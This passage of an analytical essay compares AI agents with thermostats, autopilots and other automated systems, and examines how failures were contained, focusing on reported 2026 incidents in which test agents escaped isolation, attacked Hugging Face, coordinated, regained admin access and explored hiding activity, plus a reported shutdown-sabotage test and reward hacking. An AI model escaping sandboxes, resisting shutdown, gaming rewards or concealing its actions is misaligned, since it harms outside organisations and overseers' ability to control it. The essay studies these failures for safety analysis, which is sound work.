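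Another approach that Levine describes comes from neuroscience and treats a goal as a probability distribution *g* over what the agent would like to observe. The agent then acts to avoid observations that are surprising by that standard, where the surprise of observing *x* is −log *g*(*x*). A creature whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37 °C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The household thermostat can have such a distribution as well. If *g* is a bell curve centered on 65 °F with a spread of one degree, then

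$$-\log g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-65)^2 + \text{constant}$$

A reading of 63 °F adds 2 to the minimum surprise, and a reading of 61 °F adds 8, so keeping surprise low amounts to keeping the squared error low. The same formula could describe a goal that training produced, so a goal's mathematical form does not show whether someone wrote it, training produced it, or it exists only in an observer's account.

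One can reply that some of these accounts predict behavior better than others. In the altered levels, the belief that the CoinRun agent heads for the end leads to mostly correct predictions, while the belief that it wants the coin leads to wrong ones. On this view, a description that predicts behavior in untried situations is true of the agent in some respect, even if no single part of the agent corresponds to it.

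This reply shows that the description is useful, but it does not distinguish a goal from a habit. An agent that had only learned to hold down the button for moving right would also reach the end of many levels. To tell them apart, one could block the usual path and open a longer one that first leads left. An agent with only the habit would push against the wall, while one that aimed for the end would go around. The difference matters to anyone trying to stop a system, because a habit fails at the first real obstacle.

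Researchers can also look for a model's learned goals by examining its internal activity. In another 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the programs that score models' answers during training. They then asked four teams who did not know the aim to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data and analyzing the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, failed.

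Most of the teams found the goal that researchers had planted, which is evidence that a learned goal is more than an observer's interpretation. But the three successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, so the result does not show that internal activity alone would have been enough. A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that emerges by accident, and with an accidental goal, researchers have no known answer to check their findings against.

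### Reading and changing a goal

A thermostat's owner changes its goal by turning the dial, for example from 65 °F to 60 °F. This changes one number, and an engineer who knows the control law can predict the effect on everything else the thermostat does. The owner can use a thermometer to check within a few hours whether the change has worked.

People can change some of a language-model agent's goals almost as easily, because they write its instructions in ordinary words. A user who adds "do not delete any files" can later read that sentence and remove it. But the sentence is only an input to the agent's trained policy. Training determined how much weight the agent gives such a sentence when it conflicts with finishing the task, and no setting shows the user that weight. Instructions can also come from sources other than the user. According to Levine, hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face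 incident of July 2026 adopted a goal that another AI agent had supplied.

The investigators of that incident relied on text the agents wrote while reasoning. In many current systems, such text is the closest equivalent to a thermostat's dial, but Levine reports that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Engineers can also try to change a model's behavior by altering its internal activity as it runs, but he describes this technique, called activation steering, as often brittle and unreliable.

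The remaining option is to retrain the model. The CoinRun experimenters could have done this by placing coins all over the training levels, because they knew which two aims to separate. With a system that does many kinds of work, people first have to guess which unintended aims would have looked the same as the intended one during training, and can then build a test for each one they think of.

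## Generality and the range of possible actions

A system's unintended aims are harder to guess if it does many kinds of work. People who make the continuum argument understate this difficulty when they say that AI differs from older machines only in scope and generality. But people use "generality" for three things: the number of tasks a system can do, the range of actions open to it, and whether it can pursue a goal its designers did not foresee.

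### Tasks, actions and goals

| | Number of tasks | Range of actions | Goals its designers did not foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One | Turning the heat on or off | None, only a different temperature |
| Autopilot | A few related ones, such as holding altitude or following a landing path | Moving control surfaces, adjusting thrust | None; the pilot chooses among built-in modes |
| Patriot battery | A few related ones, from tracking to interception | Launching and guiding missiles | None, though it can hit targets nobody foresaw |
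| Language-model agent | Many, in unrelated fields | Whatever its tools and permissions allow, including running new programs | Any that someone can put into words |

A thermostat can be set to any temperature on its dial, but it cannot follow the instruction "keep the pipes from freezing and use as little gas as possible". A language-model agent can act on that instruction, though it may do so badly. It can also acquire a goal from another agent or from its training that no user gave it.

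A system can work in many fields and still have few ways to act on the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give both ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools 3 out of 5 for generality, because both work in several unrelated fields. But Claude scores higher for efficacy because it can operate a computer, while the chatbot affects the world only through people who read its answers. A Waymo self-driving car can do little except drive, but its mistakes can kill people. It gets only 2 for generality and 4 for efficacy, the highest efficacy score among the four systems they assess.

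In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the extent of a system's possible actions its affordances. By their definition, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralyzed, has none, however intelligent. They suggest developers can make an AI safer by limiting its knowledge, its actions or the time over which it plans. They also warn that confining an AI to the internet restricts it less than it seems, because the head of an organization could now do the whole job remotely.

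### What a large number shows

The range of actions seems easy to measure, because one can count the possible sequences. A thermostat that makes ten on-off decisions, one a minute, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it picks 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible texts is

$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

After 333 decisions, which take a little over five and a half hours, the thermostat also has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so this is not a difference in kind.

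Most of those sequences have the same effect as others. Suppose the room warms by half a degree each minute the furnace is on and cools by half a degree each minute it is off. After ten minutes, the temperature depends only on how many minutes the furnace was on, so the 1,024 sequences lead to 11 temperatures. Counting texts also overstates the range of distinct actions, since most strings of 20 tokens are gibberish and many of the rest paraphrase one another.

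Counting results is more useful. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention empowerment, which is roughly how much a system's actions can change what it later senses. If every sequence has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the system can tell apart. For the ten decisions this is log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, compared with 10 bits for the sequences. A language-model agent would still be far ahead, because 20 tokens can be a command that deletes a folder or a message that persuades someone to send money. But the difference is one of degree. The measure also leaves out any effect a machine can't sense, such as the cold study in the house where the thermostat shared a wall with the ovens.

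### Writing and running new programs

The ability to write and run programs is a better candidate for a difference in kind. All of the thermostat's sequences act through one gas valve. Ashby's homeostat could change its own settings, but only to ones that Ashby had wired in. An agent that can run code can write programs that its designers did not provide, use them as tools, and write further programs with their help. Its designers can't list everything it could do, even if they can list all its permissions. For example, an agent asked to compare two thousand invoices can write a program that does so in seconds, although nobody gave it a tool for that task.

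An agent can decide for itself that its task requires a new program, write it, run it and correct it after seeing the result. Computers have run whatever programs people gave them since the 1940s, and compilers have long produced programs automatically, but in those cases a person decided what the program was for.

A better objection is that a program can't exceed the permissions of the computer it runs on. An agent on a computer with no network connection can write a flawless email program and still send nothing. This is true, so the structural difference matters in practice only if the permissions fail. But an agent can look for such failures by writing a program that tests every connection it has, whereas a thermostat can't search its own wiring for a second valve.

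### How long and how varied the tasks are

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes about half the time. Levine reports that the horizon on software tasks grew from seconds in 2019 to about 16 hours by May 2026, doubling about every seven months on average and faster toward the end. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the exact length of the latest long horizons is uncertain.

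Success half the time is also a low standard for most work. If a system with a 16-hour horizon were equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, it would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 14 minutes or less. Real failures may not be spread so evenly, but the length of task a system can handle clearly depends a great deal on how reliable it has to be.

Task length doesn't measure breadth, since a system that can handle sixteen-hour tasks in software could be limited to tasks of a few minutes in another field. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat task length as a sign of how complex a goal a system can pursue, which they score separately from generality. Richens and colleagues prove that it also bears on how accurate a system's world model must be.

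The use of a single model for two very different jobs gives a better idea of breadth. In July 2026, some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took part in an attack on the website Hugging Face. In August, other copies analyzed the records of that attack for three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of the model's time in six days and could not have worked so quickly without it. They had trouble checking its work, however, and report that it made errors a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying.

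### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which people use to share AI models and datasets, during a test in which each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI describes the attack in a technical report published in August. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. They reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and copied four private code repositories.

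OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Within days they had developed shared tools, a division of labor and a way to sign messages to guard against impersonation, none of which existed when the test began. This is a clear example of agents extending their own means of action.

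The two reports describe the motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' written reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without exploiting the specified flaws, but they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify them. The scorer didn't check their records, so the agents could have passed at once by submitting the answers.

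Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that earlier warnings had gone unheeded. Agents began leaving one another notes in May, and later that month an OpenAI team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access. Responders traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to a run of the same test, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI found that they had taken administrator control of it. The company took the service offline and closed the flaw they had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet by another route the next day.

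The attack seems to have ended partly by accident. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

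OpenAI then blocked the test and cut most of the research environment's network access. By 23 July it had reported every model in the research model's family shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use. It also had to clean up or rebuild the systems the agents had used, because on 19 July agents based on a different model had found material left behind by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator control. OpenAI is also developing a tool that lets responders quickly halt tests by type of agent or task. Knight Capital had similarly lacked a procedure for disconnecting its router.

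### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing its past cybersecurity tests. It found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500.

These agents did not have to break out, because a "configuration error" had connected them to the open internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). They were playing a game in which they had to break into fictional companies, and they assumed that the systems they reached were part of it. Even so, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models behaved differently once there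 were signs that the targets were real.

The earliest case dated from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended all such tests on the first day of its review, identified the three cases by the next day and notified the organizations on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* says that two of the organizations had not noticed anything.

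| | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Hugging Face: about two days. OpenAI: about nine days after the break-in began | About three months for the earliest |
| Who stopped it | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest | Anthropic suspended the tests, then found all three cases in past records by the next day |
| Harm | Code run on 41 workers, four private repositories copied | Unauthorized access to three organizations' systems |
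| Other copies | Model family shut down, with one version found late; network access cut | Review of 141,006 runs; tighter controls on tests |

The last row resembles aviation at its best, because one company's accident report led a competitor, Anthropic, to look for its own failures, which it might not have done otherwise, and to find them within days.

### Weak isolation, or boundaries as obstacles

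These incidents can be read as ordinary failures of isolation and permissions. Computer administrators have always dealt with misconfigured networks, shared passwords and neglected alerts. Knight Capital's staff overlooked emails about their router before it went out of control, and nobody explained that failure by attributing goals to the router. This reading explains most of the Anthropic cases, where the barrier was missing before the agents did anything. It also explains why the July attack lasted so long, since OpenAI had traced trouble to the test two weeks earlier and let it continue.

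The range of possible actions doesn't explain why the agents looked for a way out. Knight Capital's order router sent bad orders through the channel it already had, and it would not have searched for another if someone had closed that one. OpenAI closed the agents' first route in early July, and the agents found a second within about a day of returning to work.

On the other reading, the agents treated their boundaries as part of the problem they had to solve. The best evidence is that most of the tasks they discussed on the message board may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.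 One would expect this if agents turned to forbidden methods after permitted ones had failed.

Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI reports that one agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such behavior became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

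The July agents were taking a hacking test in which breaking through barriers was the assignment, but their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of bounds. The behavior also occurred outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet could not open some linked files and tried to break through an internal service to reach them.

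The second reading also fails to explain the Anthropic cases, in which the agents had no barrier to overcome and misunderstood where they were. Nor does it explain why the behavior depends so much on the setting. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. A fixed drive to overcome every obstacle should not weaken so much when the setting changes. Some agents that were locked out of Hugging Face assumed that the service was down or overloaded, and waited. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

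Explaining the July attack requires both readings. Weak isolation made the attack possible, but agents that stopped when they found a task impossible would not have carried it out. It was not the only case of its kind. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

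Researchers could find out how much each reading contributes by giving the research model the same unsolved tasks in a sealed copy of the test, along with an approved way to report that a task can't be done. They could then see whether it still looks for a way out. Wijk and colleagues could not run such an experiment because OpenAI had cut off access to the model, even for its own researchers.

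## What the record of containment shows about AI

Even without that experiment, one can compare the 2026 incidents with the older failures on the four measures of containment. The table omits Iran Air 655 and the October 1987 market crash because people decided to fire on the airliner and placed many of the orders in the crash.

| Failure | Time to notice | Time to stop | Harm | Other copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
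| Air France 447 | 11 seconds for the lost speeds, never for the stall | Never | 228 deaths | New probes within days, after 16 earlier incidents elsewhere |
| Qantas 72 | Warnings two minutes before the first drop | Each drop ended in seconds | At least 119 injuries | Crew procedure, then a new filter |
| 737 MAX | After the first crash | Grounding after four months | 346 deaths | Same software flew until the second crash |
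| Flash Crash | Minutes | Five-second pause, 13 minutes in | Investors' losses; nearly 21,000 canceled trades | Halts, then price bands |
| Knight Capital | At the opening, after 97 e-mails | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Attempted repair spread the fault |
| Patriot at Dhahran | Two weeks before the attack | No restart in time | 28 deaths | New software a day late |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | After firing | Not in time | 3 deaths | New safeguard contributed to the second shootdown |
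| MiDAS | Under two years | 22 months | Over 20,000 automatic fraud findings, 93 percent of them wrong | Review of about 50,000 cases |
| Robodebt | Months | Over four years | A$751 million taken unlawfully; some deaths | Refunds from July 2020 |
| Hugging Face attack | Two days at Hugging Face, nine at OpenAI | Two days | 41 workers entered, four repositories copied | Model family shut down, one version late |
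| Anthropic's three cases | Up to three months | At the start of the review | Access to three organizations' systems | Review of 141,006 runs |

A preset limit ended only one of the fast failures, the Flash Crash, and it did so before anyone understood the selling. Knight had a limit too, but nobody had connected it to anything that could block orders. The crews of the two MAX aircraft had no preset limit and had to work out the fault within minutes.

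The slow failures continued until outsiders forced the agencies to act. A recipient's test case ended Robodebt, and Michigan stopped its automatic findings after claimants' advocates complained publicly.

In six of the eleven rows (the three airliner rows, Dhahran, Robodebt and Hugging Face), someone had seen signs of the fault before it did its full damage. Getting someone with authority to act was therefore often a bigger problem than lack of information.

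### Conditions that made containment possible

Most of the older machines could act in only a few ways. MCAS could move one control surface, and Robodebt could only issue letters and debts, so anyone who wanted to stop them knew what to disconnect. A developer can give a language-model agent a similarly short list of permissions, but the agent may look for a way around those limits.

A separate circuit breaker helps when nobody has time to diagnose the problem. The exchange's five-second pause worked partly because the selling algorithm could not interfere with it. Developers can likewise cap an agent's spending, running time or network connections. Limits are harder to choose for harm that looks like ordinary work, since the same command may delete an important folder or clear out old files. The breaker also has to stay separate, because one that runs on infrastructure the agent compromises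 may fail along with it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure.

Regulators could ground the MAX quickly because every airliner has a registered owner, but an agent that arrives over the internet has no such registration. ElcomSoft, a maker of forensic software, notes that OpenAI did not identify the agents in the July attack as its own until five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer may have no way to find or recall it.

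Engineers could also read and repair the older code, such as the A330's filter, but they cannot do the same with a language model's trained numbers. This condition fails most clearly for agents, though containment never strictly required it. Air France replaced its probes long before investigators explained the crash, and a company can withdraw a model it does not understand.

Few of the older failures were fully reversible. Exchanges canceled trades and governments refunded debts, but nobody could undo a crash. Agents work mostly on digital files, which people can restore if the backups survive. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April and deleted a company's database and all its backups. A backup the agent couldn't reach would have prevented most of that loss, but backups don't help against theft. The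 July agents reached five customer datasets and some internal credentials, according to Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face can cancel the credentials, but it can't delete any copies of the datasets that someone else holds.

None of the older machines did anything to avoid being stopped. The evidence on AI agents is mixed. When a route was closed, some of the July agents found another, while others waited. The Indian Express's *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* adds that some agents explored ways to alter or conceal parts of their activity.

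In a more direct test in 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems and warned it that a script would shut it down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the script despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. It may only have been trying to finish the problems, but an agent that works around a shutdown for any reason can also undermine the other conditions for containment, by gaining new permissions or disabling a circuit breaker.

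### Narayanan and Kapoor on control

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without approving every action or trusting the system's goals. They propose adapting methods from other kinds of engineering. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. Least privilege, a rule from computer security, gives a system only the access its task requires. Monitoring alerts people when a system behaves unexpectedly.

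Some measures for containing an AI agent don't require anyone to know what it is aiming for. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. It can read orders but not payroll records (least privilege), and a separate program blocks it after $500 of refunds in an hour (a circuit breaker). If it loses its connection to the order records, it stops and passes the case to an employee (a fail-safe).

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that few tasks need superhuman speed. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a tightly scoped tool for the fast part while people control the whole system. The exchange's automatic pause supports their view. But Knight's router was also a fast, tightly scoped tool, and the people in charge of it could not stop it for 45 minutes.

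Missile batteries would be the hardest test of this division of labor, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not analyze military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

The expectation was that organizations would test a system in less critical settings before trusting it with important decisions, so that any bad behavior would show up early. In July a test did reveal bad behavior, but the test itself harmed another company.

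Kapoor and Narayanan responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They still maintain that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they reject the view, common among security specialists, that controlling agents is a solved problem. They argue that controls will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and researchers invest in them, and they want policymakers to make companies liable for what their agents do.

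AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written before the incidents, rejects their claim that external controls are enough without alignment, which means making the system itself pursue what people intend. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to an earlier step in their reasoning, where they infer that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects will arrive gradually. This objection is sound, because even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, the methods that worked on older machines could still fail to control it.

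The agents hid their tracks badly in July, and the two camps draw opposite lessons from this. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as support for continuity, because the public learned of the behavior while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, thinks later agents could conceal more. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes her saying that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That percentage is an impression, since there is no established way to measure it. The disagreement depends on whether agents' ability to hide their behavior will improve faster than companies' ability to monitor them, and one summer's incidents can't settle that.

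Kapoor and Narayanan say that a test of their framework is whether the public reaction changes companies' behavior. The early evidence is mixed. OpenAI has set up a system for disclosing incidents and used it to report six more, according to The Indian Express. But David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has resigned and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

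### Perrow and Leveson on accidents

Two theories of accidents differ on whether better controls could ever be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one event follows another with little time or slack to intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices can make matters worse by creating more ways for parts to interact, as when the launcher safeguard contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power but keeping and improving aviation.

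The engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. In her account, every system has safety constraints, such as "the router must not exceed the firm's capital", and a controller has to enforce them. The controller can be a program, a crew, a manager or a regulator. An accident happens when enforcement is inadequate, often because a controller has a wrong model of the situation, and it can happen even if no part breaks. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Its legs and software each did what their designers had specified, but the software probably mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut the engines off.

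Leveson thinks Perrow underrates what engineers can do, since they have methods other than adding backup parts. But after almost any accident an investigator can name a constraint that nobody enforced, so her own theory is useful only if people can identify the constraint beforehand.

Robodebt fits Leveson's account much better than Perrow's. The averaging rule was simple and the scheme ran slowly, but nobody enforced the constraint that the debts be lawful. The Flash Crash fits Perrow's account better, because many programs interacted within seconds.

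In the July attack, the agents improvised a message board, which is the kind of unforeseen interaction Perrow had in mind. But the coupling was loose, since OpenAI's staff had two weeks after an alert to stop the test. Leveson's account better explains why they let it continue, and it implies that a similar system could be much safer under different management.

Researchers have begun to apply Leveson's method to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) models an AI system and the people and organizations around it as one control structure, to find where control could fail. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that shares its title with Leveson's 2011 book, describes loss of control as a process more than a single moment. On that view, OpenAI's loss of control began with its response to the notes and alerts of May and June, well before the agents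 entered Hugging Face.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers run an agent 3,000 times and see no break-ins. If the true chance of a break-in is *p* per run and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians find the 95 percent upper limit by asking which *p* would make that chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

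If testers see no break-ins in 3,000 runs, they can rule out rates above about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But a rate just under 0.1 percent would still mean almost 1,000 break-ins in a million runs. At the rate in Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500, testers would see no break-ins in 3,000 runs about 88 percent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the runs fail independently of one another. Agents that share a network can fail together, as about 700 did in July. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 groups of 100, and a failure always spreads through its whole group, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 10 percent per group.

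The limit applies only to trials of the same kind, and this is its most serious restriction. OpenAI's agents were over 100 times less likely to break into outside systems in its product setting than in its research setting. A clean test in the product setting would give a limit of 0.1 percent there, but it would be compatible with a rate of 10 percent or more in the research setting. If one model's rate can differ that much between two settings, the record of thermostats and autopilots can't establish a rate for agents, however many hours it covers, because nobody knows how much a safe hour of an autopilot should count toward the safety of an agent.

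### The ceiling on harm

Even without a failure rate, one can sometimes limit how bad a failure could be. Let *N* be the number of machines that fail together, *r* the number of actions each takes per minute, *h* the worst harm a single action can do, and *T* the minutes until someone stops them. The total harm *H* then satisfies

$$H \le N\,r\,h\,T$$

A thermostat's actuator makes *h* tiny, so its owner can safely take hours to notice a fault. A missile launcher also has one main action, but its *h* is so large that even a short *T* may not help. A narrow actuator therefore limits the kind of harm a machine can do, but the amount is small only if the worst action is mild.

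A preset limit can replace *T* with a fixed ceiling. Knight's router built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute. The account had a $2 million limit, but it could not block orders. If it could have, it would have stopped the router after about a second at that average pace.

A designer can estimate an agent's *h* from its list of permissions, but the agent may be able to change every term on the right-hand side. It can write a faster program, gain access to something more valuable, recruit other agents or hide what it is doing. If the permissions hold, there is still a ceiling. An agent that can only read one folder and write a summary poses little danger by itself. The ceiling is much less certain for an agent that can send email, because the people and programs that receive its messages can take actions it can't.

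### Failures that nobody recorded

The table contains only failures that someone discovered and published, which distorts it in two directions. An operator who stops a faulty machine within a minute may never report it, so the table probably makes people look worse at containment than they are. Failures that nobody has noticed are also missing. If one began at the same time as Anthropic's earliest case and is still undiscovered, any average time to notice calculated from the table will be too short.

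The 2026 record also depends on what companies disclose. In July, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urged OpenAI to share far more details so that others could learn from the attack (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Fuller reports came in August. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, who are among the best-known pessimists about AI, stress in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) that agents had begun to break loose inside OpenAI in May, so the public learned of the problem months late.

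The number of reported incidents has kept growing. The Nation lists four hacking incidents at Anthropic and one at Meta, and reports that OpenAI's agents reached RubyGems, a widely used code repository. Outside researchers uncovered that case and said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been there but called their actions benign. The same researchers may now be searching harder than before, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the agents' behavior and how much from the search.

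### The best case on each side

Defenders of the continuum argument can grant that agents are more complex than thermostats. Their better argument is that the most effective safeguards in the record, such as trading halts and the grounding of the MAX, did not require the machine to be simple or its failure to be fully diagnosed. Similar limits can work on agents if developers put them outside the agents' reach. The July attack exploited weaknesses that known methods could have fixed, and it did far less harm than the worst older failures. Aviation became safe partly by learning from accidents and smaller incidents, and AI companies now have small incidents of their own to learn from.

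The best reply accepts all of this about the older machines but argues that AI agents are different. The older safeguards had to deal with faults, whereas the July agents looked for a way around theirs. A limit that stops today's agents may not stop more capable ones, so successes with successive agents are not repeated trials of the same kind. People can also learn from accidents only if they survive them and keep enough control to make corrections. Officials left Robodebt running for years even though it could not resist them, which is a poor sign of how they would handle machines that might.

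The defender's argument is stronger for agents with few permissions whose work people can check or undo, while the reply is stronger for agents that can reach the systems meant to contain them. Developers could test a particular safeguard by instructing capable agents to defeat it inside a sealed copy of the system. If the agents failed, that would be better evidence than the safety record of thermostats, however long, but only for agents no more capable than those tested.
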